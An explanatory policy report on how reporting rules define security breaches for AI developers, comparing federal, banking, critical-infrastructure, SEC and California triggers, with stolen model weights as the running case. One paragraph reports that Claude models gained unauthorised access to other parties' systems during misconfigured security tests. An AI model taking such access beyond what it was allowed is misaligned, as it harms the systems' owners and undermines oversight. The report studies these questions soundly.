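# Defining Security Breaches for AI Incident Reporting: Potential Access or Confirmed Harm

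## What a reporting trigger decides

In incident reporting, an organisation tells a public authority that something has gone wrong in its work. Many industries have a legal duty to do this. American hospitals report severe incidents to state agencies, airlines report certain accidents to the Federal Aviation Administration, and banks report serious computer incidents to their supervisors. California, New York and Illinois have imposed similar duties on frontier developers, the companies that train the most capable general-purpose AI models. In its brief *Information Sharing, Incident Reporting, and Incident Response for Frontier AI Risks* (2026), the Frontier Model Forum, an association of large AI developers, describes reporting as reactive because it starts when a specific event meets defined criteria. The design of the whole regime therefore depends on how lawmakers draw those criteria.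 A reporting trigger consists of the facts that oblige an organisation to report and how certain it must be of them.

Suppose a frontier developer's security team discovers that a thief has obtained an engineer's login. The login could open the storage that holds the weights of the company's best model, the learned numbers that make the model work. The team cancels the login within the hour, but the access logs have gaps, so nobody can tell whether the thief used it before then. The reporting trigger determines when a report on this incident is due.

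Existing rules would require reports at times months apart, or more. A 2017 White House memorandum to federal agencies defines a breach to include any event in which an outsider "accesses or potentially accesses" personal information, as quoted by the law firm Hunton. Applied to model weights instead, that definition would require a report at once. The bank regulators' 2021 rule covers only an occurrence that results in "actual harm" to a system or its information, according to the FDIC's *Computer-Security Incident Notification* (2021), so a bank in the same position would wait at least until it had proof that the thief had got in. California's law on frontier AI requires a report of access or theft that "results in death or bodily injury", according to the text in AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025), an entry in an online archive of AI legislation. On the facts so far, nobody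 has been harmed. Only the California law applies to AI developers as such, but the other two show that a legislature could have required a report much earlier or on a different ground.

### From attempt to harm

A rule could require a report at several points between a failed attack and an injured person. The stolen login example shows what the company would see at each point.

| Stage | In the case of the stolen login | What the developer might have to go on |
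|---|---|---|
| Attempted intrusion | Someone tries to get the engineer's password and fails | A phishing message; a run of failed sign-ins |
| Potential access | The thief holds a working login to the weight store | The password in a criminal's hands; gaps in the logs |
| Confirmed access | The company knows that the thief opened the store | A log entry from a machine the engineer never used |
| Copying | The weights have left the developer's systems | A very large outbound transfer; a copy that turns up elsewhere |
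| Misuse | Someone runs the model for an end the developer forbids | Attacks or texts that bear the model's marks |
| Harm | A person suffers injury, or property outside the system suffers damage | The injury itself, and evidence that ties it to the model |

Some breaches stop before the last stage, and some skip a stage. For example, an intruder can misuse a model by querying it on the developer's own servers, without copying anything.

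Safety researchers make a similar distinction for accidents. *Designing Incident Reporting Systems for Harms from General-Purpose AI* (Wei and Heim, 2025) describes a sequence that begins with a hazard, which is a condition of the system, and moves to a situation, in which the hazard meets the outside world. Next comes either a near miss, which is an event that could have caused harm but did not, or a harm event. The paper leaves out security incidents, which matters for anyone who borrows its scheme. Investigators of a train derailment argue about its causes and severity but know that it happened, whereas an intruder has every reason to hide the event itself.

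The "potential access" and "confirmed access" rows in the table therefore differ only in what the company knows about whether the thief opened the weight store. A trigger has two parts, a stage of the incident and a standard of proof, and a lawmaker can set them independently. A rule could combine a late stage with a low standard by requiring a report when there is reasonable suspicion that someone has copied weights. Another could combine an early stage with a high standard by requiring a report on the confirmed theft of any login that opens the weight store. The second rule would immediately and clearly cover the case above, because the login theft is the only thing the security team knows for certain.

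Most of the rules that follow use something close to one of three triggers. A potential-access trigger applies once an event has occurred that may have given an unauthorised person access. A confirmed-access trigger applies only when the organisation knows that unauthorised access took place. A confirmed-harm trigger applies only when a harm specified in the rule has followed.

The standard of proof often depends on a single verb in the rule. The bank rule gives banks 36 hours to report, and the OCC (2021), the regulator of national banks, explains that this period starts when the bank "determines" that a notifiable incident has occurred. The law firm Cooley reads this to mean that banks may in many cases reasonably exclude the time they spend investigating, and that suspected but unconfirmed harm arguably does not start the 36 hours. California gives developers 15 days from "discovering"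 a critical safety incident, its term for the reportable event.

When a report is due thus depends on what starts the deadline as well as on its length. Suppose the security team learns of the stolen login on day 1 and establishes on day 40 that the thief did open the store. A 15-day deadline that runs from potential access requires a report by day 16. A 36-hour deadline that runs from confirmed access requires one by day 41 or 42. If gaps in the logs prevent the team from ever confirming access, the first rule still requires a report by day 16, but the second never requires one.

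Some evidence suggests that companies respond to such details of wording. Wei and Heim cite research by Kesari (2023) on state laws that exempted encrypted data from breach notification. Under these exemptions, companies did not report thefts of encrypted data even when the intruder also took the encryption key, which made the encryption worthless. In states that closed this gap, consumer complaints about data breaches fell by 13.1%. Complaints are an indirect measure of breaches, and laws on personal data may not predict how AI developers behave. Still, the companies followed the letter of the exemption rather than its purpose, and AI developers' lawyers will read a trigger for weight theft just as carefully.

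### Stolen weights and stolen logins

California's statute defines a model weight as a numerical parameter that training adjusts and that helps determine how a model turns inputs into outputs. A frontier model has enough of them to fill terabytes of storage. The research organisation RAND (2024) singled out weights as the part of an AI system most in need of protection because they condense all the data, improvements in method and computing that went into the model. The computing reportedly cost $78 million for OpenAI's GPT-4 and nearly $200 million for Google's Gemini Ultra.

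A thief with a copy of the weights skips all of that. According to RAND, he also needs the model's architecture (the structure the weights fit into) and enough computing power to run the model. The architecture is harder to keep secret than the weights, and he may be able to infer it from them. RAND put the cost of the computing power at less than half a cent per thousand tokens (a token is a fragment of a word). He can then use the model "without restrictions or monitoring", because the developer's filters for dangerous requests and the staff who watch for abuse on its own service can't control a copy running on someone else's machines.

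Exfiltration is the unauthorised copying of data out of the system that holds it. It differs from unauthorised use, in which someone runs or queries a model without permission, whether or not the weights are copied. A case from April 2026 shows the difference. Quiroz-Gutierrez (2026), in *A group of users leaked Anthropic’s AI model Mythos*, relays Bloomberg's report that a handful of people in a private Discord chat gained access to Claude Mythos Preview on the day it was announced. Anthropic had restricted the model to about 40 companies. One member of the group worked for an Anthropic contractor, and the group guessed the model's location using information from an earlier leak. Nothing in the account suggests that they copied the weights, although the headline uses the word "leaked". Anthropic said that it was investigating and, according to The Next Web's *Unauthorized users gained access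 to Anthropic’s restricted Mythos AI model*, that it had found no evidence of impact to its core systems.

A developer can end access of that kind by making its machines reject the login or hidden web address. It has to know about the intruder first, and the group reportedly still had access when the story appeared about two weeks later. If the weights have been copied, however, the developer cannot disable the copies. People can pass the file on any number of times, and each copy works as well as the first. RAND counted at least one case, and arguably two, in which one of the most capable models of its day had "irreversibly leaked", and cited press reports about a Meta model in 2023 and a Mistral model in early 2024.

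Copied medical or bank records can't be recalled either, but model weights can also be used as a tool, and a more capable model is a more dangerous one. Cancelling the stolen login prevents the thief from using it again, but doesn't show whether he has already copied the weights. If he did nothing in that first hour, the incident is over. If he copied them, the damage can still be limited by warning likely targets, looking for the copy, and finding the thief. Governments are better placed than the company to do most of this, but they can't start until someone tells them about the theft.

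### Two meanings of harm

Both the bank rule and the California law require a report only after harm has occurred, but "harm" has a different meaning in each.

The bank rule, now in the Code of Federal Regulations (2023), refers to actual harm to "the confidentiality, integrity, or availability" of an information system or of the information in it. Computer security is meant to protect these three properties. Information loses confidentiality when an unauthorized person sees it, integrity when someone alters it without authority, and availability when those who need it cannot access it. Harm in this sense is harm to information, and it can occur without financial loss or physical injury.

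California's clause on model weights makes unauthorised access, modification and exfiltration reportable only if they result in death or bodily injury. A separate clause covers harm from a "catastrophic risk", which the statute measures in deaths, serious injuries and property damage on a very large scale.

If the security team finds proof that the thief copied the weights, the harm is complete under the first meaning, because the information has permanently lost its confidentiality. Under the second meaning, there is no harm yet, and there may never be any. In Wei and Heim's terms, the theft would be a harm event under the first meaning and a near miss under the second.

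Labeling a breach a "near miss" can affect whether a company must report it. In the industries that Wei and Heim surveyed, mandatory reporting generally covers severe harm events, while reporting of near misses tends to be voluntary. The Frontier Model Forum wants a similar division for AI. It argues that voluntary channels suit near misses and warning signs better, and that overly broad mandatory triggers could discourage companies from sharing them. Its members are among the companies that would have to file the reports, which is a reason to examine the argument closely but not to dismiss it. The argument is much easier to accept for a failed phishing attempt than for a completed theft of model weights, yet both are near misses if the term means only that nobody has died so far.

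A trigger tied to injury is also hard to apply when a model's weights have been stolen, because the developer must learn of the injury and connect it to its own model. Its best means of doing so is its usage records, which may show who asked for what while the model runs on its servers, but it gets no such records from a stolen copy.

### Who hears about it

"Reporting a breach" can mean telling an authority, the people affected, or the public. These reports serve different purposes, so a trigger that suits one may suit the others badly.

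A report to an authority lets a government act. California's legislature gave this reason for requiring prompt reports, which it said would inform officials of "ongoing and emerging risks to public safety" and enable the state to monitor, assess and respond. The Frontier Model Forum reasonably cautions that a duty to report does not by itself give the recipient the capacity to respond. Authorities also use reports for two longer-term purposes that Wei and Heim distinguish, learning how to prevent incidents and holding someone accountable for them. These purposes conflict because a company that expects a fine has a motive not to report. If the reporting deadline depends on when the company determines that an incident has occurred, the company also has a motive to delay that determination.

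Notifying affected people helps them protect themselves. Someone who knows that a criminal has her bank details can watch the account or change it. American rules often separate the decision to notify people from the decision to report to an authority. The 2017 White House memorandum that counts potential access as a breach also includes, according to FEDweek's *Federal Manager's Daily Report*, a framework for weighing the risk of harm to individuals and guidance on whether to notify them. For banks, the FDIC points to separate guidance on customer notice. An event can therefore be serious enough to report to officials without requiring notice to the people affected.

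Public disclosure lets customers, researchers, journalists, voters and other outsiders judge how a company or an industry is doing. It is also the hardest kind of disclosure to take back, and Wei and Heim note that sharing details of security weaknesses carries risks. California's law exempts incident reports from the state's public-records act and instead requires the Office of Emergency Services to produce an anonymised, aggregated summary each year from 2027.

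A company may address these audiences at different times and for different reasons. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) describes four incidents in which Claude models gained unauthorised access to other parties' real systems during security tests that a partner had misconfigured. Anthropic identified one of these incidents, from January 2026, only after it found a set of transcripts in August that an earlier search had missed. It says it has notified all affected parties, and it published its assessment on 9 September. The affected parties were identifiable because each system had an owner.

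Stolen model weights don't come with a list of the people at risk. Those people are whoever the thief, or anyone he passes the file to, decides to attack, and neither he nor the developer may know yet who that is. Notifying affected people provides much of the protection when personal records are stolen, but a developer whose weights are stolen has nobody to notify, so more depends on the report to an authority than in an ordinary data breach. The lack of notice to individuals also weakens one common objection to an early trigger, that it would alarm people over an intrusion that may turn out to be nothing, since a confidential report to a government office alarms very few people.

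## Federal information-security policy: potential access is enough

Federal agencies have one of the earliest reporting triggers in American law, and it rests on two definitions. The Federal Information Security Modernization Act of 2014 (FISMA), which makes the head of each agency responsible for protecting its data and computers, defines an "incident." *Preparing for and Responding to a Breach of Personally Identifiable Information* (2017) defines a "breach," which is a type of incident, and its definition includes potential access to personal information. This memorandum, usually called M-17-12, comes from the Office of Management and Budget (OMB), the White House office that instructs agencies on carrying out such laws.

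### What makes an incident

Under the U.S. Code's *Definitions* (2020), an occurrence is an incident if it "actually or imminently jeopardizes" the confidentiality, integrity or availability of information, or of a system that handles it, and does so "without lawful authority". An occurrence also counts if it violates, or imminently threatens to violate, the law, security policies, security procedures or acceptable-use policies.

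A person can jeopardise information, or put it at risk, without reading, altering or deleting it. The word "imminently" extends the definition to cases where the risk is about to arise. If an agency learns that a criminal has bought an employee's password and plans to use it tonight, that already counts as an incident. The phrase "without lawful authority" excludes the testers whom agencies hire to attack their own networks.

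The second branch doesn't require anyone to show a risk to the information. An employee who breaks the rules by moving work files to a private account has caused an incident, even if no one else ever sees the files.

If a federal agency owned the weight store in the stolen-login example, both branches would cover the theft. The thief broke the law by taking the login, and he could have opened the store at any time while it worked. Neither branch depends on whether he opened it, so the gaps in the logs make no difference. They would matter a great deal under the "actual harm" wording that the bank regulators chose instead in 2021.

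### Potential access still needs an event

The definition of a breach has two parts. The first is a loss of control, a compromise, an unauthorised disclosure, an unauthorised acquisition or "any similar occurrence". The second is that someone other than an authorised user accessed or potentially accessed personal information, or that an authorised user accessed it for an unauthorised purpose.

"Potentially" applies only to the access, and the event itself must have happened. Suppose an agency discovers that its personnel database runs on software with a serious flaw, which a skilled attacker could use to read every file. The flaw alone isn't a breach, because the agency hasn't lost control of anything and nobody has disclosed or acquired anything. This is true even though outsiders have had potential access, in the everyday sense, for as long as the flaw has existed. If the definition didn't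 require an event, it would be unworkable, since every large computer system has flaws and its owner would have to report each one.

A weakness can be hard to distinguish from an event. OMB's examples of unintentional breaches include a contractor storing personnel files in a shared folder that he wrongly believes has access controls. Even if nobody has opened the files, the agency has lost control of them, because unauthorized people can open them without attacking anything. By contrast, a software flaw leaves the agency in control until someone exploits it. The memorandum doesn't settle cases in between, such as a file that anyone can download by guessing its web address.

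A breach also doesn't have to involve a computer. OMB's examples include a box of documents that disappears in shipping, an email sent to the wrong person, and a stranger who overhears staff discussing a job applicant. Its examples of deliberate breaches include an employee who looks up a celebrity's file out of curiosity. The second kind of access in the definition covers people like her, who have a valid login and don't break into anything.

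OMB's simplest example is a lost laptop. If an employee leaves her work laptop on a train, the agency may at first know only that it has an incident. Once the agency establishes that the laptop held personal information, the incident is also a breach, even if nobody knows whether the finder has switched it on. The table applies the definition to variations on this case. Its last column is an interpretation of OMB's risk factors, because the memorandum leaves the head of the agency to decide whether to give notice.

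| What the agency knows | Is it a breach? | Does it favour telling the people affected? |
|---|---|---|
| The laptop is on the employee's desk but has a serious software flaw | No, because nothing has happened to the data | The question doesn't arise |
| The laptop is missing and held no personal information | No, though it is an incident | The question doesn't arise |
| The laptop is missing, with personal information under strong encryption and the keys safe | Yes | Probably not |
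| The agency recovers the laptop, and an examination shows that nobody opened the files | Yes | No |
| The laptop is missing, with an unencrypted spreadsheet of Social Security numbers | Yes | Yes |
| The same numbers appear for sale online | Yes | Strongly |

The four breaches in the table range from almost no danger to proven misuse. When the employee first notices that her bag is gone, she usually can't tell which one has occurred.

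### Report first, assess the harm afterwards

OMB therefore splits the response into two steps with different tests. Employees must report a suspected or confirmed breach to their agency "as soon as possible and without unreasonable delay" and may not wait for confirmation. They must report a missing phone or laptop even if they expect to find it.

OMB gives practical reasons for acting quickly. The agency may be able to wipe the device remotely before anyone reads it, and the police have a better chance of recovering it if they start early. Both measures are most useful while it is uncertain whether anyone has read the files, and wiping the device achieves very little once the agency has proof that a thief has read them.

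The same standard applies when the agency passes the report on. Its security operations centre notifies the government's computer emergency team, which was called US-CERT in 2017 and is now part of the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA). If the case calls for the police, the agency must contact them promptly, "even if the breach is unconfirmed or the circumstances are still unclear". An agency can excuse its staff from reporting only in limited circumstances where the risk of harm is negligible. Its senior privacy official must assess that risk in advance, and the agency must write the exception into its policy, so employees can't decide for themselves that a breach is too small to report.

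The agency does not assess how much harm the breach could do to the people whose information it held until after the internal report. The privacy official must consider at least how sensitive the information is, how likely someone is to access and use it, and the circumstances of the breach.

Sensitivity depends on context. A list of office telephone numbers is harmless in most agencies but dangerous if it identifies people in sensitive law-enforcement posts. Sensitivity also depends on how long the information stays useful. Because nobody can replace a fingerprint or a family's medical history, that information stays useful longer than a health-insurance number, which an agency can replace.

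Doubt about what happened first enters the assessment with the likelihood of access, which OMB treats as a matter of degree. A briefcase left in a hotel lobby for an hour is less of a worry than one left there for three days. Anyone can open a spreadsheet on a memory stick, whereas reading one tape from a set of thirty backup tapes requires special equipment. Such obstacles may matter less when the contents are valuable, because a thief will work harder to get at them.

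The official also considers who has the information and whether someone took it on purpose. If the agency can't tell a theft from an accident, it must consider the possibility of theft.

Based on this assessment, the head of the agency decides whether to notify the people affected. OMB wants notice given without unreasonable delay, but it also tells agencies to balance speed against the need to gather and confirm facts, to avoid sending several notices about one breach, and to avoid notifying people too often. If an employee emails someone's personal details to a colleague who has no need for them, that is a reportable breach, but the agency may not need to notify the person whose details were sent.

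Reporting the loss before assessing the encryption avoids the problem that Kesari found among companies that relied on state exemptions for encrypted data. Under M-17-12, an agency reports the loss of an encrypted laptop like any other. Its chief information officer then has to confirm that encryption was switched on, how strong it was and who controlled the keys. OMB warns that stolen keys or credentials may undermine the encryption. The agency still has to make the judgement that those companies got wrong or avoided, but only after it has reported the loss.

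OMB extends the same duties to contractors that hold federal information or run systems for an agency. Their contracts must require them to report suspected as well as confirmed breaches. The contracts must also require them to maintain the ability to determine what information an intruder accessed or could have accessed, and to build a timeline of user activity. A contractor with good records can confirm or rule out a potential access within days. Finally, the contract must state that reporting a breach isn't, by itself, evidence of poor safeguards, which gives contractors less reason to delay a report until they know whether access occurred.

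### When Congress must hear

Agencies must send Congress a separate report only for a "major incident", a term that OMB defines in its annual FISMA guidance. For years that guidance has applied the term to incidents likely to cause demonstrable harm to national security, foreign relations, the economy, public confidence, civil liberties or public health and safety. It has also covered unauthorised access to the personal information of 100,000 or more people.

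*Fiscal Year 2025 Guidance on Federal Information Security and Privacy Management Requirements* (Young, 2025), the latest edition, was issued in January 2025. It adopts M-17-12's definition of a breach for the whole document, so the 2017 wording remains in use. No successor had appeared by the autumn of 2026. *GAO Urges OMB to Update IoT, OT Cybersecurity Guidance* (ExecutiveGov, 2026) reports that the Government Accountability Office, which audits agencies for Congress, reviewed agencies' device security and found that OMB had issued no guidance for fiscal 2026. The White House list of OMB memoranda up to late June contains none either.

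An agency must notify the relevant committees within seven days of having "a reasonable basis to conclude" that a breach amounting to a major incident has occurred. It must supplement this report within 30 days of discovering the breach.

The threshold for reporting an incident to Congress is much higher than for reporting it to the agency, almost entirely because the incident must be more serious. The agency needs only a reasonable basis for its conclusion, and under the general test, likely harm is enough. The theft of a dangerous model's weights from a government laboratory could plausibly meet that test on the day the laboratory discovered it, whereas California's clause on weights would require a death or bodily injury first.

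Young's guidance also required CISA to publish a model design for agencies' event logs by 30 April 2025. One of the design's two purposes is to let investigators reconstruct an incident. OMB addressed logging again in a separate memorandum in May 2026. Better logs shorten the period in which an agency can say only that access was possible, but they don't change the trigger.

### Two variants for private companies

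M-17-12 applies to private companies only through contracts involving federal information. Military contractors are also subject to DFARS 252.204-7012, a clause in the defence acquisition rules with a similarly low standard of proof. The clause protects covered defence information, which is unclassified but sensitive material that includes technical data with military uses. A violation of a system's security policy counts as a compromise if disclosure, alteration, loss or copying of information "may have occurred". Contractors must report a cyber incident within 72 hours to the Defense Department, which now calls itself the Department of War. Mondaq's *Looming Incident Reporting Mandates* discusses this deadline alongside the newer rules for critical infrastructure.

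This defence clause requires a definite violation of security policy, but its "may" allows uncertainty about what happened to the information, including whether anyone copied it. OMB's "potentially" allows uncertainty about access, though the event itself must be definite. The defence clause comes close to describing a developer that finds an intruder in its weight store but can't tell whether he took anything.

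The defence clause is narrower in another respect, because it defines a cyber incident as actions taken through computer networks. A laptop left on a train would fall outside that definition until someone used it to access a network. A contractor must report an incident within three days and preserve images of the affected systems for at least 90 days, so that the department can examine them itself to settle questions the report left open.

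Congress adopted a narrower definition in the Cyber Incident Reporting for Critical Infrastructure Act of 2022 (CIRCIA). It borrowed the federal definition of an incident but removed occurrences that imminently, but not actually, jeopardise information or systems. National Law Review's *CIRCIA Final Rule Nears Completion* (2026) quotes the resulting wording, which covers an occurrence that "actually jeopardizes, without lawful authority" the information or the system. If a criminal planned to use a stolen password tonight, a federal agency would already have an incident, but a company under CIRCIA might have nothing to report until he logged in.

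A company might have an incident to report before a thief uses a stolen password, because "jeopardizes" still means putting at risk, and a thief with a working password arguably puts the data at risk. But the incident must also be substantial, and in practice that requirement probably excludes more potential-access cases than the deletion of "imminently" does. Under CISA's proposed rule, a substantial incident includes one that causes a substantial loss of confidentiality, integrity or availability, a serious effect on safety, or a significant disruption of operations. A company with a stolen password and no sign of its use would struggle to show any of these.

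Under CIRCIA, however, a company would have 72 hours to report from the time it "reasonably believes" that a covered incident has occurred, even without proof. If a developer detects a transfer of several terabytes from its weight store to an unrecognised address at night, its security team may need weeks to establish what the transfer contained. The team could reasonably believe well before then that someone had copied the weights, and the 72 hours would start then. A bank whose deadline depends on its own determination has more time to investigate.

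The act would also come closer than anything else in this group to covering AI developers. It protects all kinds of information, and the 16 critical sectors it applies to include information technology. According to the National Law Review, the proposal would cover any company in those sectors that is too large to count as a small business, and the biggest AI developers would probably be included. CISA estimated that the proposal would cover about 316,000 entities, according to Mondaq's *CIRCIA Rule Advances, Bringing New Cyber Reporting Requirements Closer* (2026).

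None of this is in force yet. CISA published its proposal in April 2024 and held town halls in June 2026 to collect more comments. *CISA Town Halls Signal Key Cyber Rule Changes Ahead* (Fein, Skeath and Leslie, 2026) treats the town halls as a possible guide to changes in the final text. CISA missed its September target and sent the final rule to the White House for review on 1 October. The review was still open on 11 November and the final provisions were still unknown, according to MeriTalk's *CISA Updates Cyber Incident Reporting Form* (2026). The National Law Review expects the rule to take effect early in 2027.

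Many commenters asked CISA for clearer definitions and lighter burdens, so the meaning of "substantial" and the list of covered companies could still change. The act itself excludes incidents that are merely imminent, so CISA can't add them back by rule. Until the rule takes effect, CISA can only encourage private companies to report to it.

### What carries over to model weights

M-17-12 would not require a frontier developer to report the loss of its model weights. The memorandum applies to agencies and, through their contracts, to the companies that handle federal information for them, and it excludes national security systems. It protects only information that can distinguish or trace a person's identity, alone or in combination with other information. Weights are a model's parameters rather than records about people. A developer that ran a chatbot for a federal benefits office would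 have to report a leak of claimants' details from the chatbot, but would not have to report a thief copying only the underlying model. The statutory definition of an incident is wider because it protects information of any kind, but it is also limited to agencies' information and the systems that agencies or their contractors run.

A legislature could borrow the policy's combination of a definite event, possible access, and an early report to someone who can act on it. It could also borrow parts of the risk assessment. Officials could weigh the permanence of a stolen model much as they weigh that of a fingerprint, and the questions about encryption, duration and the thief's intentions would need little change. But OMB designed the assessment for deciding whether to notify identifiable people. For stolen weights, it would have to serve another purpose, such as deciding how urgently the government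 should look for the copy or warn likely targets.

Who reports to whom also helps explain why the federal system accepts early reports easily. An employee who loses a laptop reports to her own agency, which reports to other parts of the same government. A developer would be reporting to an authority that might investigate or fine it, so it has a stronger motive to call an event a mere weakness. The contract term that a report isn't evidence of poor safeguards addresses this fear for federal contractors, and a statute could include a similar provision.

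M-17-12 is also workable because it specifies what it protects. A rule that required a report whenever an outsider potentially accessed "a model" would cover every stolen customer password, since each lets someone query the model without permission. A potential-access trigger for frontier AI would need to apply to something narrower, such as the stored weights of a model above a certain capability, or the internal accounts that can reach them. That trigger would cover the engineer's stolen login but not a customer's stolen password.

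## Financial rules that wait for actual harm or material impact

In January 2021 three American bank regulators, the Office of the Comptroller of the Currency (OCC), the Federal Reserve and the Federal Deposit Insurance Corporation (FDIC), proposed a reporting trigger much like the federal government's own. Banks would have had to report certain incidents involving potential as well as actual harm to information. The regulators dropped potential harm from the final text, which they published that November as *Computer-Security Incident Notification Requirements for Banking Organizations and Their Bank Service Providers* (2021). Banks have had to comply since 1 May 2022.

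### Four steps to a report

The rule works as a sequence, and a bank has no duty to report until it has passed the third step.

1. An occurrence results in actual harm to the confidentiality, integrity or availability of an information system or of the information in it.
2. The incident has materially disrupted or degraded the bank's work, or is reasonably likely to.
3. The bank determines that both of these things are true.
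4. A period of 36 hours begins. The bank must tell its main federal regulator as soon as possible within it.

The first step applies regardless of motive, so a botched software upgrade that corrupts account records counts as a "computer-security incident" just as an attack does. When one commenter asked about near misses, the regulators answered that a near miss counts only if it caused actual harm to a system or its information.

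The second step covers disruption to any of three things: the bank's ability to operate or to serve a material portion of its customers, a line of business whose failure would cost the bank a material amount of revenue, profit or value, or operations whose failure would threaten the financial stability of the United States.

Suppose malicious software encrypts a bank's backup data on a Friday night while its branches and website keep working. The bank has already suffered actual harm because it can't use its backups, and it couldn't restore its main system if that failed. The regulators list this kind of attack among the incidents that generally require a report. If the bank determines at noon on Saturday that material disruption is reasonably likely, it must notify its regulator by midnight on Sunday, even if every customer can still withdraw cash.

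The rule therefore requires confirmed harm only in its first step, where the harm is to information or a system. The second step includes future consequences, so a bank can't wait until every consequence has occurred.

Companies that run computer services for banks have a separate duty. Once such a company determines that an incident has disrupted its service for four hours or more, or is reasonably likely to, it must alert each affected bank as soon as possible. Each bank, rather than the company, judges how serious the outage is for the bank, and the bank's own 36 hours start only if it decides that the incident meets the rule's test.

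### From "potential" to "actual"

The table compares the wording of the proposal with the final text.

| Part of the rule | Proposal, January 2021 | Final rule, November 2021 |
|---|---|---|
| Harm to information or a system | "Actual or potential harm" | "Actual harm" |
| Breaches of security policy | A violation, or an imminent threat of one, is an incident | Removed |
| Disruption of the bank | The incident "could" materially disrupt, degrade or impair the bank | The incident has materially disrupted or degraded the bank, or is "reasonably likely to" |
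| The bank's judgement | It "believes in good faith" that a reportable incident has occurred | It "determines" that one has occurred |
| Time to report | 36 hours | 36 hours |

The regulators had taken the first two rows of the proposal from the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), the federal body that sets technical standards. The regulators received 35 comments, many of them from banks, technology suppliers and their trade associations. Most commenters supported having a rule and four opposed it, but most also thought the definitions were too broad. Many argued that a requirement to track and report potential harm would burden banks, flood the regulators with notices and ignore the many incidents that banks fix before any damage occurs. Several wanted to remove policy violations because these would rarely be serious enough to need prompt notice. One commenter instead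 asked the regulators to cover serious harm even when it wasn't imminent.

The OCC, Federal Reserve and FDIC accepted the majority's argument. They wrote that NIST's definition did not fully fit the rule's purposes, and that a narrower one would focus on the incidents most likely to materially harm banks. The fear of too many reports was somewhat overstated, however, because the proposal already limited which incidents banks had to report. An employee breaking a password policy would have counted as an incident, but the bank would have had to report it only if it could materially disrupt the bank.

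Removing potential harm from the rule matters most when disruption is likely but hasn't started. Suppose criminals have an administrator's password for a bank's payment system, and the bank has good reason to think they will shut the system down at the weekend. Under the proposal, the bank would have had to report this as potential harm that could disrupt it. Under the final rule, the bank can argue that it has nothing to report until the criminals read, alter or block something, because a likely disruption counts only when it follows from actual harm. The regulators encourage a bank in doubt to contact them, but don't require it.

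The change from "could" to "reasonably likely to" removed a different group of cases, those in which harm has occurred but disruption is remote. Commenters called "could" imprecise, and the regulators agreed that it covered more speculative incidents than they had intended. Under the new wording, banks would not have to report outcomes that were "merely possible, or within imagination". Some commenters wanted to limit reports to disruption that had already happened. The regulators refused because they saw substantial benefit in hearing about likely disruption too. According to the FDIC staff memorandum on the rule, they saw no need to exclude future harms altogether because they had already narrowed the range of future harms that counted.

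Commenters disagreed about the good-faith standard. Supporters liked that it protected a bank that honestly but wrongly decided an event was too small to report. One warned that a test of reasonable belief would invite officials to second-guess decisions that banks make quickly and without key facts. Critics found good faith too subjective, and the regulators replaced it with a determination by the bank. The regulators also said they generally don't expect to take action against a bank that reports by mistake. That assurance doesn't cover a bank that mistakenly fails to report, so banks have a reason to report doubtful cases.

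The regulators kept the 36-hour deadline. Commenters had suggested 48 hours, 72 hours and, for banks with less than $20 billion in assets, at least five business days. One wanted the period to start only after the bank had dealt with the threat. The regulators kept 36 hours because the notice is simple. A bank can give it by phone or email and need only say that a reportable incident has occurred. They also reasoned that prompt notice mattered more now that the narrowed rule covered fewer, more serious incidents.

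The regulators expected about 150 notifications a year from roughly 5,000 banks and savings institutions and their holding companies. They searched supervisory records and banks' reports of suspicious activity from 2019 and 2020 for signs of serious incidents, such as the word "ransomware". They acknowledged that this method might overestimate or underestimate the number. Each notification would take up to three hours of staff time, or $600 at a generous wage of $200 an hour. The estimate is a forecast, not a count of actual reports. The regulators also kept the same method for the narrower final rule, so the estimate can't show how many reports the narrowing removed.

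### Outages, not secrets

The regulators wanted early warning of trouble that could spread. If several banks report the same kind of attack, their supervisors can warn the others. If one bank can't make its payments, customers and lenders may withdraw their money, and a regulator who hears early may be able to prevent a run. Both purposes are about keeping banks running, and neither requires a report just because a thief has learned something confidential.

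An older duty covers some of these cases. Guidance under a 1999 financial privacy law directs banks to notify their regulator as soon as possible after learning of unauthorised access to sensitive customer information, or its misuse. According to the FDIC, the guidance left out incidents that stopped a bank from operating but did not expose customer data. Banks' suspicious activity reports covered some of these incidents, but could arrive up to 60 days after the bank identified the activity. The 2021 rule was meant to close that gap. The guidance therefore covers access to customer information and the rule covers disruption, but a theft of other secrets can fall outside both.

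The regulators apply the same priority in their list of seven generally reportable incidents. In each, a system has stopped working, faces an imminent threat or has to be disconnected. Examples include attacks that keep customers out of their accounts for hours, a failed upgrade, an unrecoverable system failure and hacking that disables operations. None of the seven involves only copying confidential information.

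A trigger that depends on harm suits service disruptions. One commenter observed that "a disruption in service is instantaneously apparent", whereas a security incident takes time to identify and evaluate. A bank can tell that its payment system has failed without a forensic investigation. But copying data leaves the original in place and the system running, so the owner may notice nothing for months.

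A rule with the same wording would work badly for model weights. A developer that proved a thief had copied its weights would pass the first step, but it could still serve customers as before. It could reasonably conclude that the theft hadn't disrupted its operations and wasn't likely to, so it wouldn't have to report the theft, however dangerous the model was. Even losing sales to people running the stolen copy might not qualify, because the rule covers disruption of a line of business, not lost income alone. A legislature could keep the four steps and the short first notice, but the second step would have to test for danger to people outside the company instead of disruption of the company.

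### Material to shareholders

The Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) judges an incident by its consequences for investors. In July 2023 it added Item 1.05 to Form 8-K, which listed companies use to announce important events between their regular reports. According to Morrison Foerster's *Communicating with the SEC When Your Organization Suffers a Cybersecurity Incident*, a company must disclose an incident within four business days of determining that it is material. The company must describe the incident's nature, scope and timing and its impact or reasonably likely impact.

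An incident is material if it is substantially likely to matter to a reasonable shareholder who is deciding whether to invest, according to Mondaq's *SEC Issues Proposed Rules On Public Company Cybersecurity Disclosures*. Like the bank rule, Item 1.05 covers likely consequences that haven't happened yet, but only the bank rule requires an outage. If a thief copied a drug company's unpublished formulas, the loss could change the value of its shares even if every system kept working. A listed AI developer could judge the theft of its best model to be material for the same reason. But the test concerns the risk to shareholders' money, and a very large company's small model might be dangerous to the public without mattering much to investors.

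The SEC's 2022 proposal would not have let companies delay public disclosure at the request of the police. Loeb & Loeb's *SEC Director of Corporate Finance Issues Guidance on Disclosure of Cybersecurity Incidents* mentions that the final version does provide for delay. A company can delay disclosure if the Attorney General finds that it would pose a substantial risk to national security or public safety.

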